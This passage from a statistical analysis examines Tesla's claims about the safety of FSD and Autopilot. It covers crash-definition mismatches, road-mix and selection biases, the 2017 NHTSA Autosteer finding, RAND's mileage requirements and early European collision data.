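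Koopman also concludes that Tesla may be leaving dangerous rural roads out of its highway category. He compares Tesla's assumption that non-highway driving is about three times as crash-prone as highway driving with NHTSA data showing that rural driving has 1.92 times the fatality rate of urban driving. This is weak evidence about crash rates, because rural roads are not the same as highways, and people crash more often in cities but die more often per mile in the country. The choice of roads matters more for death rates. In one Pennsylvania data set he cites, state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate of the state's turnpike. With any competent driver, a car used mostly on roads like the turnpike would look very safe compared with the national average.

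### Drivers, trucks and motorcycles

Tesla owners differ from American drivers as a whole. Goodall estimated their ages from a 2018 survey of 424 owners and calculated that adjusting for age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. This modest correction is based on Autopilot data from 2018 to 2021, when the fleet was smaller and its owners may have been less typical of American drivers than they are now.

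Income could matter as well. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may live in wealthier areas with better roads and be more mature drivers. That seems likely, but neither he nor Tesla estimates the size of the effect. Age and income are also correlated, so correcting for each separately would count some of the same effect twice.

Including trucks and motorcycles in the US average makes American vehicles look a little safer than they are, which works against Tesla. Their miles are in the federal total Tesla uses, but a crash is counted only if a passenger vehicle is towed, so a motorcycle that slides off a bend or a truck that overturns alone is left out. Trucks and motorcycles become a serious problem for Tesla when it uses its ratio to estimate lives saved.

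### The age of the cars

According to S&P Global Mobility figures that Reuters cited, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8. Nearly all carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring since the average vehicle was built, so a new car of almost any make should be safer than the average vehicle. Koopman compared Tesla's claim to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber.

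No source gives a reliable figure for the size of this effect, but there is some indication of it in Tesla's own fleet. Its modern cars, driven manually, go 2.5 times as far between major collisions as its early cars without active safety features. The two groups differ in owners and mileage as well as equipment, so 2.5 isn't a clean measure of how much safer a newer car is, but it does show that the car can matter as much as the software appears to.

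Tesla has suggested that these early cars, which are about as old as the average vehicle, can stand in for the national fleet. Koopman replies that they can't off the highway, where they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with a US average of 505,000. Benedetti's correction weakens the proxy further. Tesla compares its own cars' airbag crashes with everyone's tow-away crashes, which makes early Teslas seem close to the US average, at 855,000 miles per crash against 660,000. Against a national figure of about 2.2 million miles per airbag crash, early Teslas would have about two and a half times as many airbag crashes per mile as the average vehicle.

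The table applies the corrections that have numbers to Tesla's November 2025 headline.

| Correction | How it changes the ratio | FSD's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tesla's published figures) | – | 7.3 |
| Count airbag crashes on both sides | divide by about 3 | 2.4 |
| Give FSD a 28% highway share | multiply by 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Adjust for drivers' ages | divide by 1.11 | 1.5 |
| Adjust for the cars' ages | no reliable figure | unknown |

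These rough calculations combine data from different years, and some errors could favour Tesla while others count against it. The remaining advantage of 1.5 means a third fewer airbag crashes per mile. It is quite plausible that new cars of any make have a third fewer than a typical 12.8-year-old car. If so, the newness of Tesla's cars would account for its remaining advantage over the average American driver, without any contribution from FSD.

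A fairer test would compare Teslas on FSD with other new cars, ideally ones with similar technology. Koopman names General Motors' Super Cruise as the obvious rival, but the available figures aren't comparable, because GM advertises zero at-fault crashes in 700 million miles, while Tesla counts crashes regardless of fault.

### What insurance losses add

Insurance claims are evidence about Tesla's record that doesn't depend on the company's own reporting. Insurers can receive a claim even if the crash destroyed the car's modem, and they can compare Teslas with other recent models rather than with the whole national fleet, which includes many older cars.

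Koopman says that data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, show Tesla's loss rates to be "nothing special", and he describes its record on injury and medical claims as lackluster. Injury and medical claims are the relevant ones because Teslas can be expensive to repair, which would inflate the cost of damage claims but not medical bills.

This is decent evidence against the idea that Teslas are several times safer than comparable cars, and it fits with the airbag comparison, in which their advantage over the national average vanished. But it is of very little use for judging FSD, which accounted for only about 11% of the miles driven across Tesla's three groups in the February 2026 figures. Even if FSD cut crashes by a factor of 2.4 on those miles, the fleet's crash rate would fall by only about 6%, which insurance tables could easily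 miss. Koopman also notes that the IIHS classes features like FSD as conveniences, not safety features. A study of claims by heavy FSD users would be much more informative, and Tesla is well placed to do one because it sells insurance.

### The 32,000 lives

Tesla's estimate that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year depends on the national comparison. It also assumes that the whole country switches to FSD, according to TeslaMagz, a fan site. Estimating what would happen if everyone adopted a protective measure is common and reasonable in public health, but this estimate requires many other assumptions to be true.

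The starting toll works out to about 37,000 deaths and 2.2 million injuries, each roughly nine-tenths of the yearly American total. Motorcyclists make up about 15% of road deaths, so Tesla must have included them, and the objection that every motorcycle would have to become a Tesla is fair. Some motorcyclists would survive because the cars around them drove better, but Tesla's ratio doesn't measure that.

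The calculation also assumes that FSD would work as well on the miles where drivers now choose to drive themselves, and that people would supervise it as carefully as current users do. If everyone had FSD, the average driver might watch the road less carefully than customers who chose to buy it.

Correcting the ratio affects the estimate far less than the assumption about how widely people use FSD does. At a threefold reduction, the same method still gives about 25,000 lives saved a year, because preventing two deaths in three is not far from preventing six in seven. At the 1.5-fold reduction left in the table, it gives about 12,000 to 13,000, and if the age of the cars explains the remaining difference, it gives zero. But people drove only 4.4 billion miles with FSD in the year to early 2026, about one mile in 750 of American driving. At the usual human rate, about 44 fatal crashes would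 be expected over that distance, and a sevenfold reduction would prevent about 38 of them.

Preventing thirty-eight fatal crashes a year would be a real achievement, and the number would grow with the fleet. But the Swedish regulators who received the figure of 32,000 were deciding whether to allow a supervised feature in a country with around 200 road deaths a year. They couldn't use the estimate to work out how many Swedes FSD might save, even if Tesla's American ratio were sound.

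### Tesla's reply

Tesla concedes in its notes that the US average is imperfect, but says it kept adjustments to a minimum to avoid adding its own bias. It argues that comparing Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually already clearly shows the benefit, and that the US average, "even with its limitations", "simply reinforces that conclusion".

Leaving data unadjusted skews a comparison when the two sides count different things. Tesla adjusted the data to get a highway split and a minor-collision rate, and it could have filtered the federal sample for airbag crashes with less guesswork than either adjustment took.

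The word "reinforces" is also too strong. Evidence reinforces a conclusion only if it could have come out differently. Tesla's US averages for highways, other roads and minor collisions could not have come out differently, because Tesla derived them from the same manually driven cars. Only the overall average is independent, and most of its apparent support comes from the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by towing.

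Tesla is right, however, that critics who refute the sevenfold claim have not refuted the comparison within its own fleet. In its European file, Tesla reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower with FSD than with manual driving, depending on the type of road. Those figures avoid the mismatch in crash definitions and mostly avoid the problem of comparing new cars with old ones. They do not show whether the same driver, on the same road in the same conditions, crashes less often with FSD on.

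## Are Teslas safer with the system switched on than off?

Tesla's best evidence on this question is a study in the file it prepared for European regulators, which it made public in September 2026, according to EVwire. The study compares 1.9 billion miles driven on FSD (Supervised) with 25 billion miles driven manually in Teslas with active safety features, all in North America from January to October 2025.

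This study is better than anything Tesla had published before. It gives separate counts for four kinds of road, so readers can do their own calculations. Tesla also froze the data and spent several months checking them with RDW. According to Tesla, the audit checked whether the company had assigned each collision to the right kind of driving and whether it had counted any twice. Such an audit makes the counts more trustworthy, but it can't show why they differ.

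### Collisions by type of road

Tesla's four road classes follow federal definitions. Highways are limited-access roads with no pedestrians or cyclists. Arterials are the other main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads are residential and service streets. The table gives major collisions on each class and the incidence rate ratio, which is the FSD collision rate divided by the manual rate. The last row combines all four classes.

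| Road class | FSD miles (millions) | FSD major collisions | Manual miles (millions) | Manual major collisions | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 11,409 | 2,430 | 0.55 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 2,511 | 1,153 | 0.31 | 0.22–0.45 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 8,258 | 6,275 | 0.50 | 0.43–0.59 |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 2,812 | 2,810 | 0.60 | 0.45–0.79 |
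| All roads | 1,912 | 382 | 24,990 | 12,668 | 0.39 | – |

Each interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with chance variation in counts of rare events. All four intervals lie well below 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The gap is similar for minor collisions, which are more numerous. FSD had 1,153 of them, at 0.41 to 0.52 times the manual rate, depending on the road.

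This is a much smaller advantage than the sevenfold one in Tesla's advertising, but halving airbag crashes would still be very valuable. Koopman had made a similar correction using the public report of November 2025, dividing FSD's 8.9 million highway miles per major collision by the 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The result was a factor of 1.8, which is the inverse of the highway ratio of 0.55.

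### How much the road mix explains

The ratio for all roads, 0.39, is lower than the ratio on three of the four road classes. As in the comparison with the US average, this is because FSD drove more of its miles on highways, 63% against 46% for people driving themselves.

Tesla's own rates show how much of the advantage comes from this. On average, manually driven Teslas had 0.507 major collisions per million miles. At that rate, the 1,912 million FSD miles would have produced 969 collisions. But the manual rate was 0.213 on highways, 0.459 on arterials, 0.760 on urban collectors and 0.999 on local roads. Applying each rate to the miles FSD drove on that class gives the number of collisions to expect if people had driven the same mixture of roads themselves:

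1,206 × 0.213 + 201 × 0.459 + 423 × 0.760 + 82 × 0.999 ≈ 752

So software that made no difference would have shown 752 collisions instead of 969, an apparent reduction of 22%. FSD actually had 382, which is 49% fewer than 752. The road mix therefore explains 217 of the apparent reduction of 587 collisions across all roads, and something else explains the other 370. After adjusting for the road mix, FSD travels about twice as far between major collisions as manual driving, rather than 2.5 times as far. With 382 collisions, chance could move that result by roughly a tenth in either direction.

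Tesla's road classes are coarse. With only two classes, highways and everything else, the same calculation would have given 789 expected collisions. Tesla's finer split gives 752, because off the highway FSD drove relatively more on arterials and less on residential streets. An even finer split, such as by individual junction, might lower the figure again. Tesla acknowledges in the file that differences may remain within each road class.

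### Which miles drivers hand over

Tesla concedes that it does not control for traffic, weather, darkness or the complexity of the driving. These factors matter because drivers don't turn FSD on at random.

A driver who distrusts the system at a particular junction will take over before reaching it, so the miles through that junction, and any crash there, count as manual driving. Goodall notes that drivers often disengage Autopilot to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, both of which are riskier than staying in lane. Some assistance features also don't work in rain or snow. Koopman also mentions reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which is difficult for human drivers too.

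Weather may affect Tesla's comparison of FSD with manual driving. In its quarterly figures, FSD's rate of major highway collisions was 40% of the manual rate from January to March 2025 and 62% from April to September. We would expect this difference if drivers kept FSD off on icy roads. But there were only 25 FSD highway collisions in the winter quarter, so part of the difference may be luck, and FSD may also cope better with winter than people do.

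This selection would have to be strong to explain the whole advantage. If bad conditions tripled the crash rate and made up 20% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles, FSD would look 21% safer even if it had no effect on safety (1.10 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.79). Correcting for this would raise the road-adjusted ratio from 0.51 to about 0.65. It would take three separate factors of that strength to cancel the advantage completely. Weather, darkness and difficult junctions are candidates, but they overlap, so their effects would not simply multiply.

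Selection may also bias the comparison against FSD. People may like to use it in dull, crowded traffic, where small crashes are common. Koopman cites ample anecdotal evidence of drunk drivers relying on it to get home, which would make the software look less safe than it is.

Tesla's data on tiredness show how hard it is to tell cause from effect. The cabin camera recorded 0.44 signs of fatigue per thousand highway miles with FSD on and 1.34 with it off. Tesla concludes that FSD leaves drivers less tired, which may be right, since steering for hours is tiring. But the drivers who used FSD may have been fresher to begin with, for example because they used it more in the daytime. The study should count alertness as a benefit if FSD causes it, but adjust for it as a confounder if alert drivers are more likely to choose FSD. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and it is small,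 with under four million miles in total.

### Newer cars and different owners

The FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, the cameras and computer that Tesla began fitting in 2023. Tesla limited the group this way because Hardware 4 is the version it wants to launch in Europe. The manual group includes every Tesla with active safety features, some of them many years older. The FSD cars are therefore newer on average, and their owners chose a feature that many other Tesla owners don't pay for.

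Tesla has already shown that it can deal with this problem. For a separate study of lane changes in late 2025, it compared FSD with manual driving only in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD, so both groups had the same cars and the same kind of owner. Tesla could have used this control group in its main collision study too, where it would have been much better than the whole fleet.

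The lane-change results, however, are too good to be a fair measure of the software. FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while drivers had 528 in 106 million, so FSD's rate was 99% lower. Across all highway driving in the same file, FSD had only about half as many minor collisions per mile as people. The most likely reason is that FSD can wait for an easy gap or stay in its lane, whereas a person who is about to miss an exit may force the move. If a driver takes over halfway through a bad lane change, the collision may also be counted as manual driving. Matching the cars and owners does not help much if FSD and drivers are doing different manoeuvres.

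The file also shows that manually driven Teslas had 45% fewer major collisions per highway mile in Europe than in North America, which suggests how much can depend on where and by whom a car is driven. The gap between FSD and manual driving on North American highways is the same size.

FSD's improvement on town streets between 2024 and 2025 is evidence in Tesla's favour that its critics have mostly overlooked. In 2024, FSD had 67 major collisions on urban collectors and local roads combined, barely better than the 75 or so expected at the manual driving rates for those roads. In the same months of 2025 it had 211, compared with 403 expected at manual rates. The manual rates hardly changed between the two years. Drivers were also choosing where to use FSD in 2024, so a constant habit of avoiding hard streets can't explain why the gap widened so much in a year.

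Tesla attributes the change in how people use FSD to version 13 of the software, which came out at the end of 2024, and it is reasonable to credit that release with much of the improvement in safety. A change in users may also explain the improvement, since FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times, but people who trust a system more usually leave it on in harder places, which would make its record worse. The improvement shows that FSD became safer than it was before. Whether the 2025 version is safer than the driver still depends on how much the choice of miles favored FSD in both years. On highways, FSD's crash rate rose by 17%, which is within the range of chance.

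This evidence makes it more likely than not that people using FSD in 2025 crashed less than they would have without it. The benefit is probably smaller than the 49% that remains after adjusting for roads, because most of the known biases favour Tesla. The published data are not enough to work out how much smaller.

### The 2017 finding on Autosteer

Caution is also sensible because earlier comparisons of this kind have not held up well. The best known came from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, which after the fatal Florida crash of May 2016 investigated 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the investigation, identified no defect but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

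In the attached report, NHTSA also compared crashes with airbag deployment before and after the cars received Autosteer, and reported that the crash rate dropped by almost 40%. Fortune (2017) presented this as support for Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives. Musk tweeted NHTSA's sentence about the drop the same day.

NHTSA's study design was better than Tesla's later reports in one respect. It counted all the miles a car drove after Autosteer was installed, whether or not the driver had switched it on, so drivers could not improve the result by using it only on easy roads. But NHTSA didn't have reliable mileage data, which it needed to calculate a crash rate.

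This emerged only because Quality Control Systems, a small statistical firm in Maryland, sued for the data. The firm had requested it in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act, but NHTSA refused, saying disclosure could harm Tesla's competitive position. The government released the data 641 days after the request. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) then grouped the cars by what Tesla had recorded about the moment Autosteer was installed.

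| What the data recorded | Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before Autosteer | Airbag crashes and miles after Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| One reading before installation and a later one after it | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| A reading only after installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
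| No reading around installation | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

The bottom row gives NHTSA's result, a 39% fall from 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer to 0.81 after. But 18 of the 86 crashes before Autosteer came from cars to which NHTSA had assigned no miles for that period. Removing only those 18 crashes reduces the fall to 22%.

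The 8,881 cars in the second row were driven about 59 million miles between the two mileage readings, and nobody knows how many of those miles came before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA left those miles out of both the before and after totals. If Autosteer was installed halfway through them on average, the crash rate in this group fell by about 30%, but if it was installed at the end, the rate rose by about 60%. The data fit either result, so they can't support a claim about safety.

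Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete mileage. Their crash rate rose by 59% after they received Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not prove that Autosteer was dangerous, though critics of Tesla have sometimes treated it as proof. There were only 32 crashes before and 64 after, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a slight rise to more than a doubling. The sample is also biased against Autosteer, because it leaves out cars wrecked before they could receive the feature but includes cars wrecked afterwards. Quality Control Systems itself did not vouch for the data, and noted that, oddly, cars appeared less likely to crash the further they drove.

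Other safety features also confuse the comparison. Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer arrived, so some of the miles driven before Autosteer lacked them, and they may account for some of the later improvement. The firm pointed out that NHTSA could have asked for data on cars of the same models and years whose owners never had Autopilot. If their crash rates had fallen by a similar amount, Autosteer could not have been the reason.

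NHTSA told Claims Journal (2019) that it was reviewing the report "with interest". By May 2018 it had begun to call its own assessment cursory. Insurance records from the same period suggest a smaller benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurers' claims, found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, but with no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

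### Autopilot after adjustment for roads

Tesla's quarterly reports seemed to show a large safety benefit from Autopilot. Averaged over the eleven quarters to March 2021, Teslas on Autopilot had a crash rate 43% lower than Teslas driven with active safety features only. Goodall wanted to know how much of this difference came from Autopilot's use on freeways.

Tesla had not published the road mix, so he took it from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of drivers in the Boston area, in which 25 of the 28 cars were Teslas with Autopilot. It found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. From the 3,500-driver study he used for age, he took the finding that crashes were about twice as frequent per mile off the freeway. Relative to the average for all roads, the rate was 0.58 on freeways and 1.17 elsewhere.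 Goodall could then estimate Autopilot's crash rate if its drivers had used freeways for 28% of their miles, as the people in the larger study did:

adjusted rate = reported rate × (0.28 × 0.58 + 0.72 × 1.17) ÷ (0.93 × 0.58 + 0.07 × 1.17)

The second bracket is much smaller than the first, so the adjustment raises Autopilot's rate by about 62%. In the first quarter of 2021, for example, it rises from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because the manual road mix was already close to 28%.

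Over all eleven quarters combined, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. Autopilot did worse than manual driving in two of the quarters. The 11% correction for drivers' ages does not change this comparison, because it uses one age profile for all Tesla owners.

These results describe old software and depend on borrowed data, including 28 cars in one city, as Goodall acknowledges. They don't tell us how safe FSD is now. The 2025 study doesn't need his method because Tesla has since published its collisions by road class. Still, FSD has a better case than Autopilot. Road mix explained only a little over a third of FSD's apparent advantage, compared with about three quarters of Autopilot's, because people use FSD on many more kinds of road.

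Tesla's old comparison looked much more favourable to Autopilot after January 2023, when the company merged its two manual categories and restated past quarters. Tesla said it had found duplicate records and events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) shows that Autopilot's rates fell by only 3.6% on average, while the manual rates rose sharply. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 48.8 manual crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The new combined figure was 101.6.

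A combined average should be close to the figure for the group with the most miles. The revised figure for early 2020, the quarter with the most even mix, would require Teslas to have driven about 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them. This is very unlikely, because automatic emergency braking switches itself back on at the start of every drive, and a survey of cars of various makes found 93% of such systems turned on. In eight of the eleven quarters, the new figure was higher than both of the old ones, which is impossible for an average of the two.

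The revised figures made Tesla's safety claim much stronger. By the original figures, Teslas on Autopilot in early 2021 went about twice as far between crashes as those driven manually with active safety features. By the revised figures, they went 4.7 times as far as Teslas not on Autopilot. Goodall considers several explanations, including an unusual way of classifying crashes and the loss of some data, and says that choosing between them would require more information from Tesla. He discloses that he has worked as a paid expert for people suing Tesla, but his arithmetic is easy to check, and Tesla's own later data support it. In the 2025 study, Teslas driven manually with active safety features had 51 major collisions per 100 million miles, close to the original average of 49 and far from the revised average of 72. The fleets and years differ, but the revised figures were probably too high,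 and Tesla relied on them for its claims in later years.

### How to isolate the software's effect

A better study would compare the same person on the same stretch of road with FSD on and off. Major collisions are too rare to do this by counting crashes per driver, since a typical Tesla has one about every two million miles. A case-crossover design, a method used in epidemiology, avoids this problem by starting from the crashes. For each crash, the researcher checks how often FSD was on during the same driver's earlier trips over that stretch, at a similar hour and in similar weather.

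If FSD made no difference to safety, it would be on in about the same share of crashes as of ordinary trips. Suppose it was on in 30% of drivers' earlier trips but only 15% of their crashes. The odds of its being on would be 0.43 in the earlier trips and 0.18 in the crashes. Dividing the second by the first gives about 0.41, or roughly 59% fewer crashes with FSD. Each driver is compared with themselves, so differences between drivers in age, income, car and neighbourhood don't affect the result.

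Tesla says it can't currently sort fleet mileage by all the relevant conditions. A case-crossover study would need to know the conditions for only a few hundred crashes and the trips matched to them. A car's position and the time are enough to look up the weather and the light. Goodall similarly suggests that carmakers record anonymous details of where, when and by whom each system is used, and sample short segments of ordinary trips to compare with the crash records.

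Even this design can't account for every reason a driver may turn FSD off. Something may already look wrong, such as an erratic truck ahead, and records of weather and location won't show that.

Tesla could offer FSD free for a year to randomly chosen owners, and compare all their driving, with FSD on or off, with that of similar owners who did not get the offer. Random selection would prevent systematic differences between the two groups' drivers or roads. The trial would measure the overall effect of giving drivers access to FSD, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to permit it. That effect includes harms that a comparison of miles can miss, such as drivers becoming less attentive even when they are driving themselves.

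Such a trial would be large, but Tesla could run it. If FSD halves major collisions on the miles it drives, and people given access use it for 40% of their driving, their major collisions should fall by 20% overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the group without FSD would need to have about 350 major collisions, which would take about 700 million miles of driving. At 12,000 miles a year per car, the trial would need about 58,000 cars in each group for one year, from an American fleet of more than three million. Including minor collisions would cut the number of cars needed to about a quarter.

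The size of the trial needed depends heavily on how much people use FSD. If they used it for only 10% of their miles, the expected fall in crashes would be 5%, and the trial would need about a million cars in each group. Tesla could reduce this problem by recruiting only owners who say they want FSD. It could also randomise the order in which cars receive a major software release, which would take almost no extra work because it already sends updates over the air in stages. That would measure the gain from one version to the next, and could have tested the jump in FSD's record on town streets after version 13.

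## How many miles does it take to show that a car is safer?

A trial of FSD would need a lot of driving because major collisions are rare, and deaths are far rarer. On American roads, about one person dies for every 83 million miles driven. That is about eighty lifetimes of driving, using Tesla's figure of roughly a million miles per lifetime. A system could therefore drive many millions of miles without killing anyone and still be less safe than the average driver.

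### Chance and small counts

Suppose a car has a fatal crash rate of *r* per mile and covers *m* miles. The expected number of fatal crashes is *rm*, but the actual number depends partly on luck. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of exactly *k* crashes:

P(k) = e^(−rm) × (rm)^k ÷ k!

The probability of no crashes is therefore e^(−rm). If we split the distance into *n* short stretches, the car gets through each one safely with probability 1 − rm/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − rm/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rm) as the stretches get shorter.

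Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. For a car with a clean record, e^(−rm) falls to 5% when *rm* reaches about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. This gives the zero-event rule:

miles needed with no events ≈ 3 ÷ r

If one event happens during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 ÷ r.

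Estimating a rate takes much more driving than showing that it lies below some limit. A Poisson count of *n* events has a standard deviation of √n, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √n as a fraction of the count. Reaching a margin *p* therefore takes (1.96 ÷ p)² events, which is 15 for a 50% margin, 96 for 20% and 384 for 10%. When researchers compare two groups, most of the uncertainty comes from the group with fewer events.

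These formulas assume that crashes are independent and that their rate is constant. In its European file, Tesla checked this by comparing the average and variance of daily crashes, which should be equal for a Poisson count. They were nearly equal for FSD's major highway collisions, with an average of 0.47 and a variance of 0.49. Manual highway driving had an average of 8 and a variance of 29, probably because bad weather causes many crashes on the same day. Tesla sensibly used a model with wider intervals for that comparison.

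### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-event rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, it would have to drive until it had 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if it were about as safe as human drivers.

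A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars.

NHTSA estimated a higher rate for 2024, 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which reduces the two requirements to 250 million and 8 billion miles. Rates between 1.1 and 1.3 give requirements of roughly 230 to 270 million miles and 7.4 to 8.7 billion miles. The true requirements are slightly higher because one crash can kill several people, so deaths are not fully independent.

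A safer car needs more miles for a precise estimate of its death rate, but fewer to show that it beats human drivers. If a system halved the death rate, its developer would need 16 billion miles to see 96 deaths and estimate the rate to within 20%. Showing that the system beats human drivers would take only about 1.7 billion. Human drivers would cause about 20 deaths over that distance, and the system about 10. A count of 12 or fewer would be statistically significant, and the system would have about an 80% chance of achieving that. A system that cut deaths by only 20% would need about 12 billion miles for the same chance.

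### Tesla's mileage and its missing death rate

RAND had test fleets in mind, but Tesla's customers do the driving. When owners passed 10 billion miles on FSD in 2026, Electrek noted that Musk had indicated 6 billion would be enough, and called the new threshold a moved goalpost. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026) reports that Tesla put its worldwide assisted-driving total at more than 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17.1 billion miles, by November.

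That is about twice RAND's larger requirement. If the total counts FSD alone, as it appears to, about 205 people would have died over that distance at the 2024 American rate. Even if FSD had halved the rate, there would have been about 103 deaths, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. Tesla therefore has enough mileage to measure FSD's death rate, but it still doesn't publish one. Tesla left federal fatality data out of its US average because fatal crashes and airbag crashes differ too much in severity, but it could still compare deaths separately.

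According to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla announced that total on 2 December 2026 without saying whether it included miles with human monitors. Waymo had passed 200 million. Even if no one had died over either distance, both would fall short of the 250 million death-free miles needed.

### The first European crashes

Tesla's European customers began using FSD in April 2026, and Tesla soon began publishing comparisons of it with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. The first release covered eight weeks in the Netherlands (Tesla North, 2026). *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) describes the July release, which added Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium, counting each country from the day it gave approval. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026)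 gives the counts up to 24 August.

The table shows how many collisions FSD would have had at the manual rate on the same type of road, and the range of ratios compatible with chance. The ranges treat the manual rate as exact, which makes little difference because the manual counts are much larger.

| Period from 10 April 2026 | Roads | FSD km (millions) | FSD collisions | Expected at manual rate | Tesla's ratio | 95% range |
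|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 5 June | Highway | 16.6 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.9 or more |
| To 5 June | Other | 7.0 | 3 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.6–8.1 |
| To 26 July | Highway | 41.9 | 0 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 2.3 or more |
| To 26 July | Other | 23.8 | 6 | 17.0 | 2.8 | 1.3–7.7 |
| To 24 August | Highway | 65.5 | 3 | 15.5 | 5.1 | 1.8–25 |
| To 24 August | Other | 36.6 | 9 | 25.0 | 2.7 | 1.5–6.1 |

The June sample was too small to show much. Off the highway, the data were compatible with FSD crashing anywhere from an eighth as often as people to almost twice as often. By July, the gap was statistically significant on both types of road. If FSD had crashed at the manual rate, the chance of no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres would have been e^(−8.6), about one in 5,400.

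Tesla appears to have counted zero FSD collisions as one to get its ratio of 8.5, since dividing by zero gives no finite answer. At the manual rate of 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres, FSD would have had 8.59 collisions over the distance it drove, and dividing by one and rounding down gives 8.5. The same method reproduces the June highway ratio of 3.4 reported in Value the Markets' *Tesla's FSD Safety Data*, and Tesla rounded its other ratios down too.

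Counting zero as one is defensible. If FSD's true advantage had been about twelvefold, there would have been an even chance of a clean record, so 8.5 could be an underestimate. But the data could support only the claim "at least 2.3 times", and Tesla knows how to calculate such limits. Its European file reports no major collisions in FSD's first 3.4 million miles on American arterial roads in 2024, with an upper limit of 1.08 per million miles. The manual rate was 0.59, so by Tesla's own calculation that clean record did not show that FSD was safer than manual driving.

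In the next four weeks, FSD cars had three highway collisions in 23.6 million kilometres, and the claimed overall advantage fell from 5.2 to 4.1. The drop doesn't mean the software got worse, since 4.1 was well within July's margin of error. FSD also drove a larger share of its distance on highways than people did. If it had crashed at the manual rate on each type of road, it would have had about 40 collisions by late August instead of 12. That is an advantage of 3.4, with a range of 1.9 to 6.5. Chance doesn't explain the gap, but drivers' choice of when to use FSD still could.

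It's also unclear how serious these collisions were. IT之家 described the July highway result as no *major* collisions, while Thai and Alvarez wrote only of collisions. The collision rate per kilometre for manually driven cars in the July release was about 2.7 times the European major collision rate in Tesla's file, so the count probably includes some minor collisions.

Collision counts published without the distances driven can mislead even more. Matta's *150 vs. 1* reported that FSD had one collision off the highway in Belgium, compared with 150 for manually driven Teslas. If Belgians drove about twenty times as far manually as with FSD, as drivers in the five countries did overall, manually driven Teslas would have had seven or eight collisions over the same distance in which FSD had one.

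No European release can show whether FSD prevents deaths. Vasquez's *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* gives 675 Dutch road deaths in roughly 140 billion vehicle-kilometres in 2024, or 4.8 per billion. By the zero-event rule, FSD would need about 620 million kilometres without a death to show that it beats that rate, six times what European customers had driven by late August. At their pace of about a million kilometres a day, reaching that distance would take another seventeen months.

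### A million miles with trained drivers

Before European customers could use FSD, Tesla tested it in Europe with its own trained drivers. Tesla's file lists about 994,000 miles on FSD, with zero major or minor collisions "observed due to FSD performance".

Ordinary European Tesla drivers would probably have had about one collision over the same mixture of roads, and only a one-in-four chance of a major one, based on their collision rates and the fleet's miles on each type of road. A system no safer than those drivers would therefore have had about a 35% chance of avoiding any collision. Tesla's trained drivers also had no collisions in the nearly two million miles they drove by hand to collect training data, so the record doesn't show whether the software is safer than they are.

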